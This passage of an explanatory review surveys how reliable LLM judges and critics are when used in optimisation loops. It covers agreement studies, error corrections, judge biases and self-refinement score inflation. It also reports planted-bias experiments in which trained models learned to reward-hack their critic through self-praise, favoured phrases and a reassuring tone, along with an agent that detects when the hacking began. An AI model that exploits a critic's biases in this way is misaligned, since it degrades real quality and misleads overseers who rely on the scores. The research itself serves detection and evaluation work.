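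Sometimes people disagree because they read a criterion differently, and pooling their grades doesn't resolve that. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had five researchers grade 30 answers from an assistant used at the drug company AstraZeneca. The researchers agreed fairly well on whether an answer was complete, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.63. On relevance, clarity of structure and whether the assistant had kept to its proper scope, kappa was between 0.12 and 0.27. One researcher marked a single answer as failing the scope criterion, while another marked 13. No model judge could match both researchers. A majority vote mostly reflects the more permissive reading, so a judge that disagreed with it might just be stricter.

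### Criteria in law, science and medicine

Judges that check criteria in expert fields reach similar levels of agreement. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts graded answers to 50 legal tasks from six models. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with them on an average of 79.4% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.589. That is slightly below the 0.61 recommended in Google's Chrome for Developers guide, *Build an expert judge*. In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models clear up vague or contradictory requests in computational science, two judges had kappas of 0.64 and 0.70 on one of the two main measures, and both had 0.47 on the other. Agreement was weakest on measures where the human raters also disagreed most.

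For a critic in a loop, the direction of the errors matters as well as their number. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a range of candidate critics before choosing GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B for their training runs. The candidates graded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, produced before the model went through that training. The reference judge was the majority vote of a panel of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In the table, a missed credit is a criterion that the critic rejected but the panel accepted.

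| Critic | Agreement: medical | Agreement: science | False credits: medical | False credits: science | Missed credits: medical | Missed credits: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
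| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The weakest critics erred mostly by giving undeserved credit. These false credits made up 60% of GPT-4o-mini's errors in medicine and 82% in science, and more than 95% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's in both. In an optimisation loop, giving undeserved credit is more dangerous than wrongly withholding it, because the model being revised can raise its score by writing answers that receive more false credits.

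The paper calls the two kinds of error false-positive and false-negative rates, but they appear to be shares of all criteria, because agreement and errors add up to 100% in each field, apart from rounding. If so, the chance that a judge credits a criterion the panel rejected must be higher than the reported false-positive rate. For example, if the panel rejected half of the medical criteria, Qwen3-30B-A3B credited about three-quarters of those, and GPT-5 about 9%.

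Mahmoud and colleagues also checked the panel against medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The panel's members reached a macro-F1 of 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100, which the paper describes as within the range of agreement between human experts on similar tests. GPT-OSS-120B did just as well, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, about 4 and 6 points lower. The gaps were 9 and 16 points when the panel's verdicts were the reference instead of the experts'.

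The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because the measures differ and the experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Still, the experts' labels give no reason to trust the panel more than GPT-OSS-120B. Disagreements among the experts may hide a real difference between the two. Strong models may also agree with one another partly because they make the same mistakes.

A judge's verdict on one criterion can depend on how many others it checks at the same time. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, give the example of a chatbot that encouraged a parent to try melatonin, a sleep aid, with a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the same rule as part of a long set. Every judge in the study became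 less consistent as the set of rules grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. By contrast, Mahmoud and colleagues found that grading each medical criterion separately changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points. Their normal prompt requires an explanation and a verdict on every criterion, which may stop a critic from overlooking parts of a long rubric.

### Grading the same answer again

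A judge's agreement with itself is easier to measure because it requires no human labels. Granqvist and colleagues ran their candidate judges three times on the same 30 questions. Fleiss's kappa between the runs was 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5. The human researchers graded five of the questions twice and gave the same verdict 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Five questions is a small sample, but the better models were probably at least as consistent as the experts.

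A judge's consistency depends on how developers run it. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and as little as 70% at temperature 1. *Smoothing Out LLM Variance for Reliable Enterprise Evals* (Siegel, 2025) reports that scores on identical tests at the data company Scale AI varied by as much as 15% from day to day. Siegel attributes this to providers processing requests in batches, combined with model designs that use only some of the model's parts for each piece of text.

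A judge can be consistently wrong. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability in Norman and colleagues' study, 0.992, but a kappa of only 0.29 on JudgeBench. It also had the strongest bias towards one position in a pair, which makes verdicts more repeatable. *The Stability Trap* (2026) warns that a judge may repeat its verdict while giving different reasons. In loops that pass the critic's comments to the model being revised, a steady score could therefore accompany contradictory advice.

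In October 2026 Google published advice on auditing judges, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* as three steps. First, developers should have the judge grade the same output several times and treat large swings as a sign that the rubric may be too ambiguous. Second, they should compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a chance-corrected measure because a lenient judge looks accurate on a test set in which most items are valid. Third, they should use a separate judge for each criterion and have at least two different models grade each output. Google suggests that comparing the models can reveal a decline in grading quality without immediate human review.

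Agreement between model judges is weak evidence that they are right, although disagreement is a useful warning. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this with five judges from three providers. An editor model rewrote the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most. This increased the judges' agreement with one another more than rewriting other parts did, but it did not bring them closer to human raters. Their agreement with people was slightly lower on all three datasets, including HealthBench, though the differences could be due to chance.

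### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

A judge that makes mistakes can still yield an accurate average if developers know how often it makes them. Sensitivity is the share of criteria truly met that the judge marks as met. Specificity is the share of criteria truly not met that it marks as not met. The pass rate that developers observe is a mixture of correct passes and false credits:

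observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a model judge's pass rate for the judge's errors. Suppose people grade a sample of answers, and the critic passes 95% of the criteria they pass (its sensitivity) and fails 80% of the criteria they fail (its specificity). If the critic then passes 65% of criteria in a larger set, the estimated true rate is (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 60%.

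In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, by the Singapore group AICET, a related method cut the largest error to 1.2% by fitting a correction to five sets of human grades, which took about 200 hours of work. A majority vote of the 14 judges left an error of 14.8%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the formula becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator approaches zero. With a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, like those of the lenient judges in Singapore, the denominator is 0.21, so an error of one point in the observed rate shifts the corrected rate by almost five points. Having too few labels also makes the correction unreliable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tried it on a film dataset where specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

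### When optimisation changes the error rates

The correction also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on new answers as on the labelled sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of reviewers' comments, but its labelled sample contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human. The paper called it a "plausible but untested assumption" that the same error rates applied to those pairs.

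The assumption that the critic's error rates stay the same is much less plausible in an optimisation loop, because the loop favours answers that the critic overrates. Suppose optimisation cuts the critic's specificity from 0.80 to 0.50 while its sensitivity stays at 0.95, and the observed pass rate climbs from 65% to 80%. A developer who corrects both pass rates with the old error rates calculates that the true rate rose from 60% to (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 80%, a gain of 20 points. With the new specificity, the true rate after optimisation is (0.80 + 0.50 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 67%, a gain of 7 points.

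In this example, raw agreement with people would fall from 89% to 80%, which many agreement studies regard as good. A developer who tested the critic only on the original answers would miss even that fall. The table of candidate critics has the same limitation, because it gives their errors on answers from a model that had not yet been trained with any critic, and not on answers optimised to score well with them.

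Even without optimisation, an unchanged judge may lose its agreement with people because users start asking for different things, as Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) point out in *PromptOps*. Better answers may also be harder to grade. *Autorubric* (2026) compared the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on research reports from three systems, and found a kappa of 0.654 for the weakest system's reports and 0.398 for the best system's. Kappa tends to fall when nearly all verdicts are the same, which may account for some of the difference. But *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), which used three frontier judges and answers from 32 models, also found that the judges graded high-quality answers least consistently. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers, which an optimisation loop depends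 on, had an average correlation of 0.72.

Detecting a fall in specificity from 0.80 to 0.50 takes few human grades. If people identify 30 unmet criteria, the estimate of specificity has a standard error of about 0.09, so a true value of 0.50 would rarely look like 0.80. If the true pass rate is 67%, people would have to grade about 90 criteria, on answers from the current stage of the loop, to find 30 failures.

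## Experiments that isolate one bias at a time

Agreement studies count a judge's errors but rarely show what triggers them. The trigger matters in an optimisation loop because the model being optimised can exploit an error only if it can produce the trigger. Researchers look for triggers by changing a single feature of an answer, such as its length, and checking whether the grade changes. They also plant a known bias in a critic and train a model against that critic to see how the bias affects the model.

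### Changing one feature and nothing else

The first method works only if the change doesn't affect the answer's quality. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), for example, has a language model rewrite maths solutions in textbook style, with instructions to keep the same steps and final answer, including any mistakes. A higher grade should then come from the styling. But a rewrite might also make the text clearer, which would deserve a better grade. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) checked for this with human raters, whose ratings showed no measurable change in quality after rewrites that added length, emotion or an appeal to authority.

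Verdicts also change by chance. To allow for this, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent every unaltered prompt twice. They tested seven language models as pairwise judges: five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two older ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Their measure is

excess = share of verdicts that change on altered prompts − share that change on a plain repeat

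Suppose a judge changes 10 verdicts in 100 by chance, and the altered feature alone would change 20. Random variation reverses 2 of those 20 changes and changes 8 of the other 80 verdicts, so 26 verdicts change in total, 16 more than by chance alone. The measure can understate the feature's effect, as it does here by giving 16 instead of 20, but it cannot overstate it.

### Answer order

Order bias was one of the first biases researchers described, and it has almost disappeared from strong judges. Swapping the two answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the 2026 models, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older ones. Soumik gave five judges pairs of identical answers, and none favoured either position by more than 4 percentage points. This test is easier because a judge can call identical answers a tie.

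Small judges are still sensitive to answer order. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the answers changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% of those from the much stronger MiniMax models. Some of those changes were probably due to chance.

Order bias can return with cheaper critics. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 language model. All eight had an order bias, of up to 24 verdicts in 100, despite an instruction to ignore the order. This bias affects only pairwise loops, because a critic that grades one answer at a time sees no answer order. Converting a language model into a decision model can also add bias of other kinds. When a sentence claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B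 changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27.

### Length and formatting

Soumik also wrote pairs of answers that differed only in length or only in formatting, so that the right verdict was a tie. For these pairs, the table gives the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one. A positive number means the longer or formatted answer won more often. The formatted answers used markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text.

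| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Formatting mattered more than length for every judge except Llama. Some of the preference for markdown may be reasonable, because headings can make a text easier to read. But when two people compared 30 of the pairs, they chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

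Length bias is less predictable, because its direction as well as its strength varies between judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, whereas all five 2026 models penalised it. They could detect this because they padded the better answer in some pairs and the worse one in others. If a test pads only the worse answer, a judge that penalises padding looks unbiased or even unusually accurate. Penalising padding is arguably not an error, since padding does make an answer worse. But an optimisation loop could still exploit a bias against length, for instance by cutting warnings that the reader needs.

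A detailed rubric may weaken the effect of length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), long answers gained nothing from their length when judges followed such a rubric. This is weaker evidence than a matched pair would give, because the study compared existing answers instead of lengthening them. Google's guidance on auditing judges, which Lagonsin reports, also warns of a halo effect, in which polished writing raises scores on unrelated criteria.

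### Confident and emotional tone

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers sound more assertive. With a plain prompt, this shifted the probability of the verdict by 0.04 to 0.11. One alternative prompt kept the shift to 0.02 or less, and another raised it to between 0.08 and 0.14.

Hedging may have the opposite effect. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested judges on answers to job-interview questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave a mark of 1 to a candidate who would "try to" take feedback constructively and learn from it. The judge cited a lack of detail, which is a fair complaint about a one-sentence answer, so the example alone does not prove that the hedge lowered the mark.

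Emotional wording had the largest effect in Lukassen and colleagues' tests of decision models. They used versions of correct answers that sounded cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. One angry answer, for example, correctly calculated the price of two cars but complained about having to explain it. Giving the better answer such a tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Language models were also affected, the 2026 models at least as much as older ones. Across the tests of padding and tone, the accuracy of the five 2026 judges fell from 94–98% to 77–84%.

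Part of that fall may be justified. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict while others changed almost none, which could mean that certain rewrites damaged the answer's clarity as well as its tone. Settling this would require human grades of the same rewrites.

### When the favoured answer may really be better

A critic might also overrate text from its own model or family. Comparing the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives to others does not isolate this bias, because a model that writes the best answers should score them higher. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. On a 7-point scale, Kimi K2.6 rated its own work at 4.88 and other models' work at 3.79. Nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's work among the best, so the gap is not clear evidence of self-preference.

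One solution is to compare different judges' grades of the same answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracts a "gold" score that stands in for real quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank given by outside judges. The answer's quality cancels out in both comparisons, provided the outside grades are sound.

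Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a further confound, which is that a model that answered a question poorly may be unable to recognise poor answers to it, whoever wrote them. They therefore took prompts on which the judge's own answer was the worse of two, and replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. On one set of general requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average 38% chance of winning, only 5 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Most of the judges were older open models, and the remaining bias was often greater in the larger ones.

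Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, repeated this 30 times, and then judged all the selections. Each model's selections were still recognisable, and a simple classifier identified their source half the time, compared with a tenth of the time by guessing. Two judges used only one or two scores for nearly every selection. Among the other eight, self-preference was only 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge.

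The bias returned when the prompt included an authorship label. The judge scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own than when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made it. A loop can avoid this by hiding authorship from the critic. If a model comments on its own draft within one conversation, the context may act as a label, which could contribute to the score inflation that occurs when models refine their own text.

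### Self-preference on a rubric

Rubrics ought to leave less room for self-preference, because each criterion asks for a narrow verdict. To test this, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. For each judge they calculated

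self-preference ratio = false-credit rate on its own outputs ÷ false-credit rate on unrelated models' outputs

The false-credit rate is the share of failed criteria that the judge marks as met. On coding tests, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B. GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to spot, so the researchers grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and 0 in the easiest. GPT-5 got 97% of all verdicts right and so gave few false credits to any model, which makes the ratio of 20 less dramatic than it sounds. On simple writing instructions, only two of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

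On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel's majority vote did, after adjusting for its general leniency. The excess was 10.9 points for Gemma 3 4B and zero for Llama 4 Maverick. The bias was stronger for criteria that describe faults and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals. Pairwise grading produced much more self-preference than grading by criteria.

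It is harder to establish that judges favour other models from their own family. The two larger Gemma judges overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3 to 4 points, which Pombal and colleagues interpret as a family effect, but two Llama and two Qwen judges overrated it by 3 to 5 points. The preference may also extend beyond family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies judges that never grade their own outputs, cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them.

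*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no self-preference under its rubric. It used two judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and neither scored its own answers more than 0.003 higher than the other's. With only one model per family, the study could not separate self-preference from other differences between the judges. Self-preference therefore seems to depend on the judge and the criteria, and is usually smaller than raw comparisons suggest.

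If the critic's self-preference adds the same bonus to every answer, the bonus cancels out in GRPO training, as general leniency does. A bonus that varies between answers may be more dangerous, because a revised model from a different family could raise its score by writing more like the critic.

### From a moved grade to a trained habit

A bias that changes a grade won't necessarily influence an optimisation loop, because the revised model may never produce the favoured feature, or may lose more on other criteria than it gains. A bias can also affect training without changing any verdict. In several of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, a typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without its verdict changing. Such shifts would affect a loop that uses this probability as its reward.

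Wang and colleagues ran their planted-bias experiments in a set-up they call the Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL (CHERRL). They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench. Two critics graded each answer, both running on Qwen3.5-27B. One applied the rubric normally and gave a "clean" score. The other looked only for a planted feature. The training reward was

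reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

Each run used one planted feature: certain favoured words, a warm or reassuring tone, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed format. On HealthBench, the favoured wording was a closing phrase such as "feel free", and the self-praise bias rewarded a note claiming that the answer met the user's needs. The clean score served as the reference for real quality. Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean critic's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

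### When the hacking began

To date the start of hacking, Wang and colleagues combined two signals. The first was the average gap between the reward and the clean score. Because the bonus was 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of answers received it. The second was how often text-matching rules found the trick in answers with a reward of at least 0.99. They smoothed both signals over five steps and looked for the first step where both passed their thresholds. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds, took the most common result as the onset, and reported the earliest and latest results as a range.

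Six of the eight settings produced hacking. The exceptions were a warm tone on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench, probably because the model rarely wrote that way in those tasks.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset step (range) | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench | Favoured words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
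| VerInstruct | Favoured words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

This definition of onset requires the trick to spread but does not require quality to fall. In the training curves, the clean score levelled off or declined while the reward kept rising.

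### Why some biases are found sooner

The odds ratio in the table measures how often the planted feature accompanied successful answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. An answer counted as successful if its clean score was above 0.5.

odds ratio = odds of the feature among successful answers ÷ odds of the feature among unsuccessful answers

If the feature appears in 10 of 100 successful answers and 17 of 100 unsuccessful ones, the odds are 10/90 = 0.11 and 17/83 = 0.20. The odds ratio is therefore 0.54, close to the figures for self-praise. A ratio of 1 would mean the feature was equally common in both groups.

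When the ratio is high, training makes the feature more common by reinforcing the good answers that contain it. The feature tends to appear in poor answers when the ratio is low, and their low clean scores offset part of the bonus. The order of the onsets within each dataset matches this explanation exactly.

The evidence is weaker across datasets. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both sizes, format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than favoured words on HealthBench, yet the model discovered it about 190 steps later. The ratios also varied by around 0.1 between runs of the same setting. How common a feature is at the start probably matters too, and the odds ratio does not measure this. GRPO can reinforce a trick only after it has appeared in some answer, and the researchers themselves explain the lack of hacking in the two settings without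 it by the rarity of the feature.

A larger bonus made hacking start earlier. For favoured words on HealthBench, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. A larger bonus did not speed up the spread of the harder format trick, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers at every bonus size.

### What the hacking cost

Wang and colleagues then tested the trained models without the planted bonus. They tested the models trained on VerInstruct with IFBench, a separate test of instruction following.

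| Training | HealthBench score after training on HealthBench | IFBench score after training on VerInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Clean critic | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Favoured words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Tone | 43.2 | no hacking |
| Format | no hacking | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

On HealthBench, the biases towards favoured words and tone removed much of the gain from training, but both models still scored higher than before training. The model trained with the self-praise bias scored 11.3 points below the cleanly trained model and 6.7 points below the untrained one. Self-praise did the most damage on both datasets, although it took the longest to appear.

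Some of this damage would not have shown up on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs. The self-praising model from VerInstruct scored 10.5 on that test, higher than the 8.5 of the cleanly trained model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the tricks also led the Arena-Hard judge to favour the self-praising model's answers.

The planted biases are much simpler than natural ones. Each run had one bias, which was either present or absent and added a fixed bonus equal to half the range of the clean score. The "your own" label in Chae and colleagues' experiment moved scores by only about 7% of the available range. Natural biases also overlap and vary from prompt to prompt, so the onset steps in CHERRL can't predict when a loop with an ordinary critic will go wrong. The clean critic presumably had natural biases too, and the gap between the two scores could not show whether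 the loop exploited them.

### Finding the onset from training logs

Developers with an ordinary critic have no clean score to compare with the reward. Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent that estimates when reward hacking began from the training log. It can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards at each step, but not the clean scores or bonuses. The agent compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the trick, and measures how often the trick appears at different steps, then narrows the search to the period in which it spread.

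The best version, running on Qwen3.5-plus, detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the onset was off from the reference by an average of 20 steps. Most of the total error came from the format run, where its estimate was 82 steps late but still within the range. In the other five runs it was off by 4 to 16 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had an average error of 33 steps with the same model and 46 with Claude Opus. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs, even when it was also given the rewards.

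The agent identified when a trick began more accurately than it identified what the trick was. On HealthBench, it labelled the favoured-words bias "length inflation", although the evidence it cited was the "feel free" phrase. A developer would need to read that evidence before changing the critic. The test also left out the two runs without hacking, so it did not measure how often the agent raises a false alarm. The agent worked from complete logs, in which late answers made each trick obvious, but during a live run it would have to recognise the trick while it was still rare.

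## Experiments that revise answers or prompts without training

In the planted-bias experiments, models trained for between 68 and 478 steps before they began to exploit their critic. A loop that rewrites an answer or a prompt usually runs for three to twelve rounds and does not change the weights, so it has far fewer chances to find an exploit. But the model making the revisions normally reads the critic's comments, which describe what would raise the score. To test whether the texts improve, researchers check them against known answers, human grades, or grades from judges outside the loop.

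### Early gains and outside tools

Self-Refine, introduced in 2023, is a loop in which one model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) puts the gains from Self-Refine at 5 to 40 percentage points, depending on the task.

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) added outside tools. The model searched Google or ran a program to check its answer, wrote a critique based on the results, and corrected the answer. On factual questions it made at most three corrections. The researchers also ran the loop without the tools, so the model had to rely on what it already knew. Each row of the table averages three datasets. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer.

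| Model and task | First answer | Loop without tools | Loop with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, factual questions (F1) | 62.1 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| Text-Davinci-003, factual questions (F1) | 59.7 | 59.7 | 65.3 |
| ChatGPT, maths (% correct) | 76.5 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| Text-Davinci-003, maths (% correct) | 72.9 | 78.0 | 80.2 |

Search produced most of ChatGPT's gain on factual questions and all of Text-Davinci-003's. The tools mattered less in maths, where most of the improvement came from one dataset of problems about tables.

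Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruct-of-Reflection*, ran CRITIC and a version without tools for several rounds with GPT-3.5 on two sets of school maths problems. Accuracy went up and down, and at worst fell by 2 to 3 points. It rose steadily only when they counted corrected answers and ignored right answers that became wrong. They concluded that CRITIC's published gains came from revising only the wrong answers, which requires knowing in advance which ones are wrong. This can't explain the figures in the table, which come from runs where CRITIC could revise every answer. But knowing which answers are wrong does give a large advantage. On one of the two datasets, ChatGPT gained 11.4 points when CRITIC revised only wrong answers, compared with 5.7 when it could revise all of them.

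Revision often turns right answers into wrong ones. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on criticising and correcting their own solutions to maths and multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy fell by 1.8 to 5.1 points for five of them and rose by 3.3 points for the sixth, o1-mini, the only one built to reason at length before answering. For most models, correcting wrong answers typically raised accuracy by less than 5 points, while making right ones wrong often lowered it by more than 10.

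### The essay experiment

Many loops revise texts whose quality is a matter of judgement. Pan and colleagues tested such a loop on 23 personal essays by college applicants, all written in or before 2019. One model was both author and critic. In each of five rounds, it rated the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, and suggested improvements. It then rewrote the essay using those comments.

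The experiment also varied how much history each role was given. The author and the critic each got either one or three earlier rounds, which makes four combinations. With 23 essays in each combination, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each produced 92 sequences of drafts.

To check the scores, Pan and colleagues hired 23 people with a humanities background to grade the essays using the same rubric. Three people graded each draft. No grader saw more than one draft from the same sequence, so they could not reward a draft simply for being a later version. A fresh copy of the critic also graded each draft without the history of comments and revisions.

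With GPT-3.5, the critic in the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The critic's scores then rose and levelled off well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The fresh copy of GPT-3.5, which had not taken part in the revisions, gave the same drafts scores close to the human ones throughout, so using GPT-3.5 as a grader does not by itself explain the inflation.

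The problem seemed to get worse when author and critic shared the same history. The critic clearly scored essays higher than people did when both roles saw the same number of earlier rounds, and the gap was wider when both saw three rounds instead of one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant. It is odd that the critic's inflation seemed to depend on how many rounds the author saw. Pan and colleagues suggest that identical context leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. With only 23 essays per combination, though, a real gap could easily have missed significance.

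The trend also differed across the rubric's four items. Both the human and critic scores for grammar and punctuation kept rising. Human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one round or fell in the last few rounds.

GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5, and human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds. But GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as both author and critic, and the experiment did not pair a stronger critic with a weaker author. The improvement may therefore have come from a better author, a better critic or both.

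### Scores that rise while quality stays flat

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tracked the same kind of self-grading over ten rounds and measured self-bias as a model's average score for its own output minus a reference score.

Six models translated sentences from four less widely used languages into English, wrote texts that had to include about 30 given concepts, and solved maths problems. A model's rewrite replaced the previous version only if the model itself scored it higher. Self-bias grew in all three tasks.

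In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice as a statement about four rats. GPT-4 and a human grader both gave this first attempt −11 on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 means a perfect translation. Two rewrites changed little more than the wording, for instance from "he added" to "he elaborated". GPT-4 gave the last version 0, but the human grader still gave it −11.

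Xu and colleagues based most of their translation results on an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation. They also had a graduate student grade 50 translations from the start of the loop and 50 from the end for three models. Measured against the student's grades, self-bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5, which had little room to rise because the maximum is 25. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations. A single grader is weak evidence, but the automatic measure showed the same pattern.

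Some of this growth would occur without any favouritism, because a rule that keeps only higher-scoring rewrites also keeps some that scored too high by chance. Such luck can't explain the 8-point gap that GPT-4 had before the first rewrite. The loop did bring real gains where the model could easily find its mistakes. GPT-3.5 covered all the required concepts in about 2% of its first texts and about 20% by the fifth round, after which actual coverage levelled off.

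Revision can also make an answer worse even when the critic's advice isn't at fault. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into web code, criticise the result and revise it seven times. A program scored every version from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched the correct table. For 476 financial tables, the average score fell from 0.792 to 0.772, with almost half of the drop coming in the first revision. For 272 tables from other documents, the average barely changed because losses on 26% of the tables offset gains on 21%.

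Kim then repeated the loop without the critic's comments, asking the model only to improve its last version. On the 99 financial tables for which both runs finished, the decline was the same size with or without the comments. The damage apparently came from rewriting a mostly correct table whole. Telling the model to preserve the table's structure made severe losses rarer but did not raise the average above that of the first version.

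### Early and late rounds

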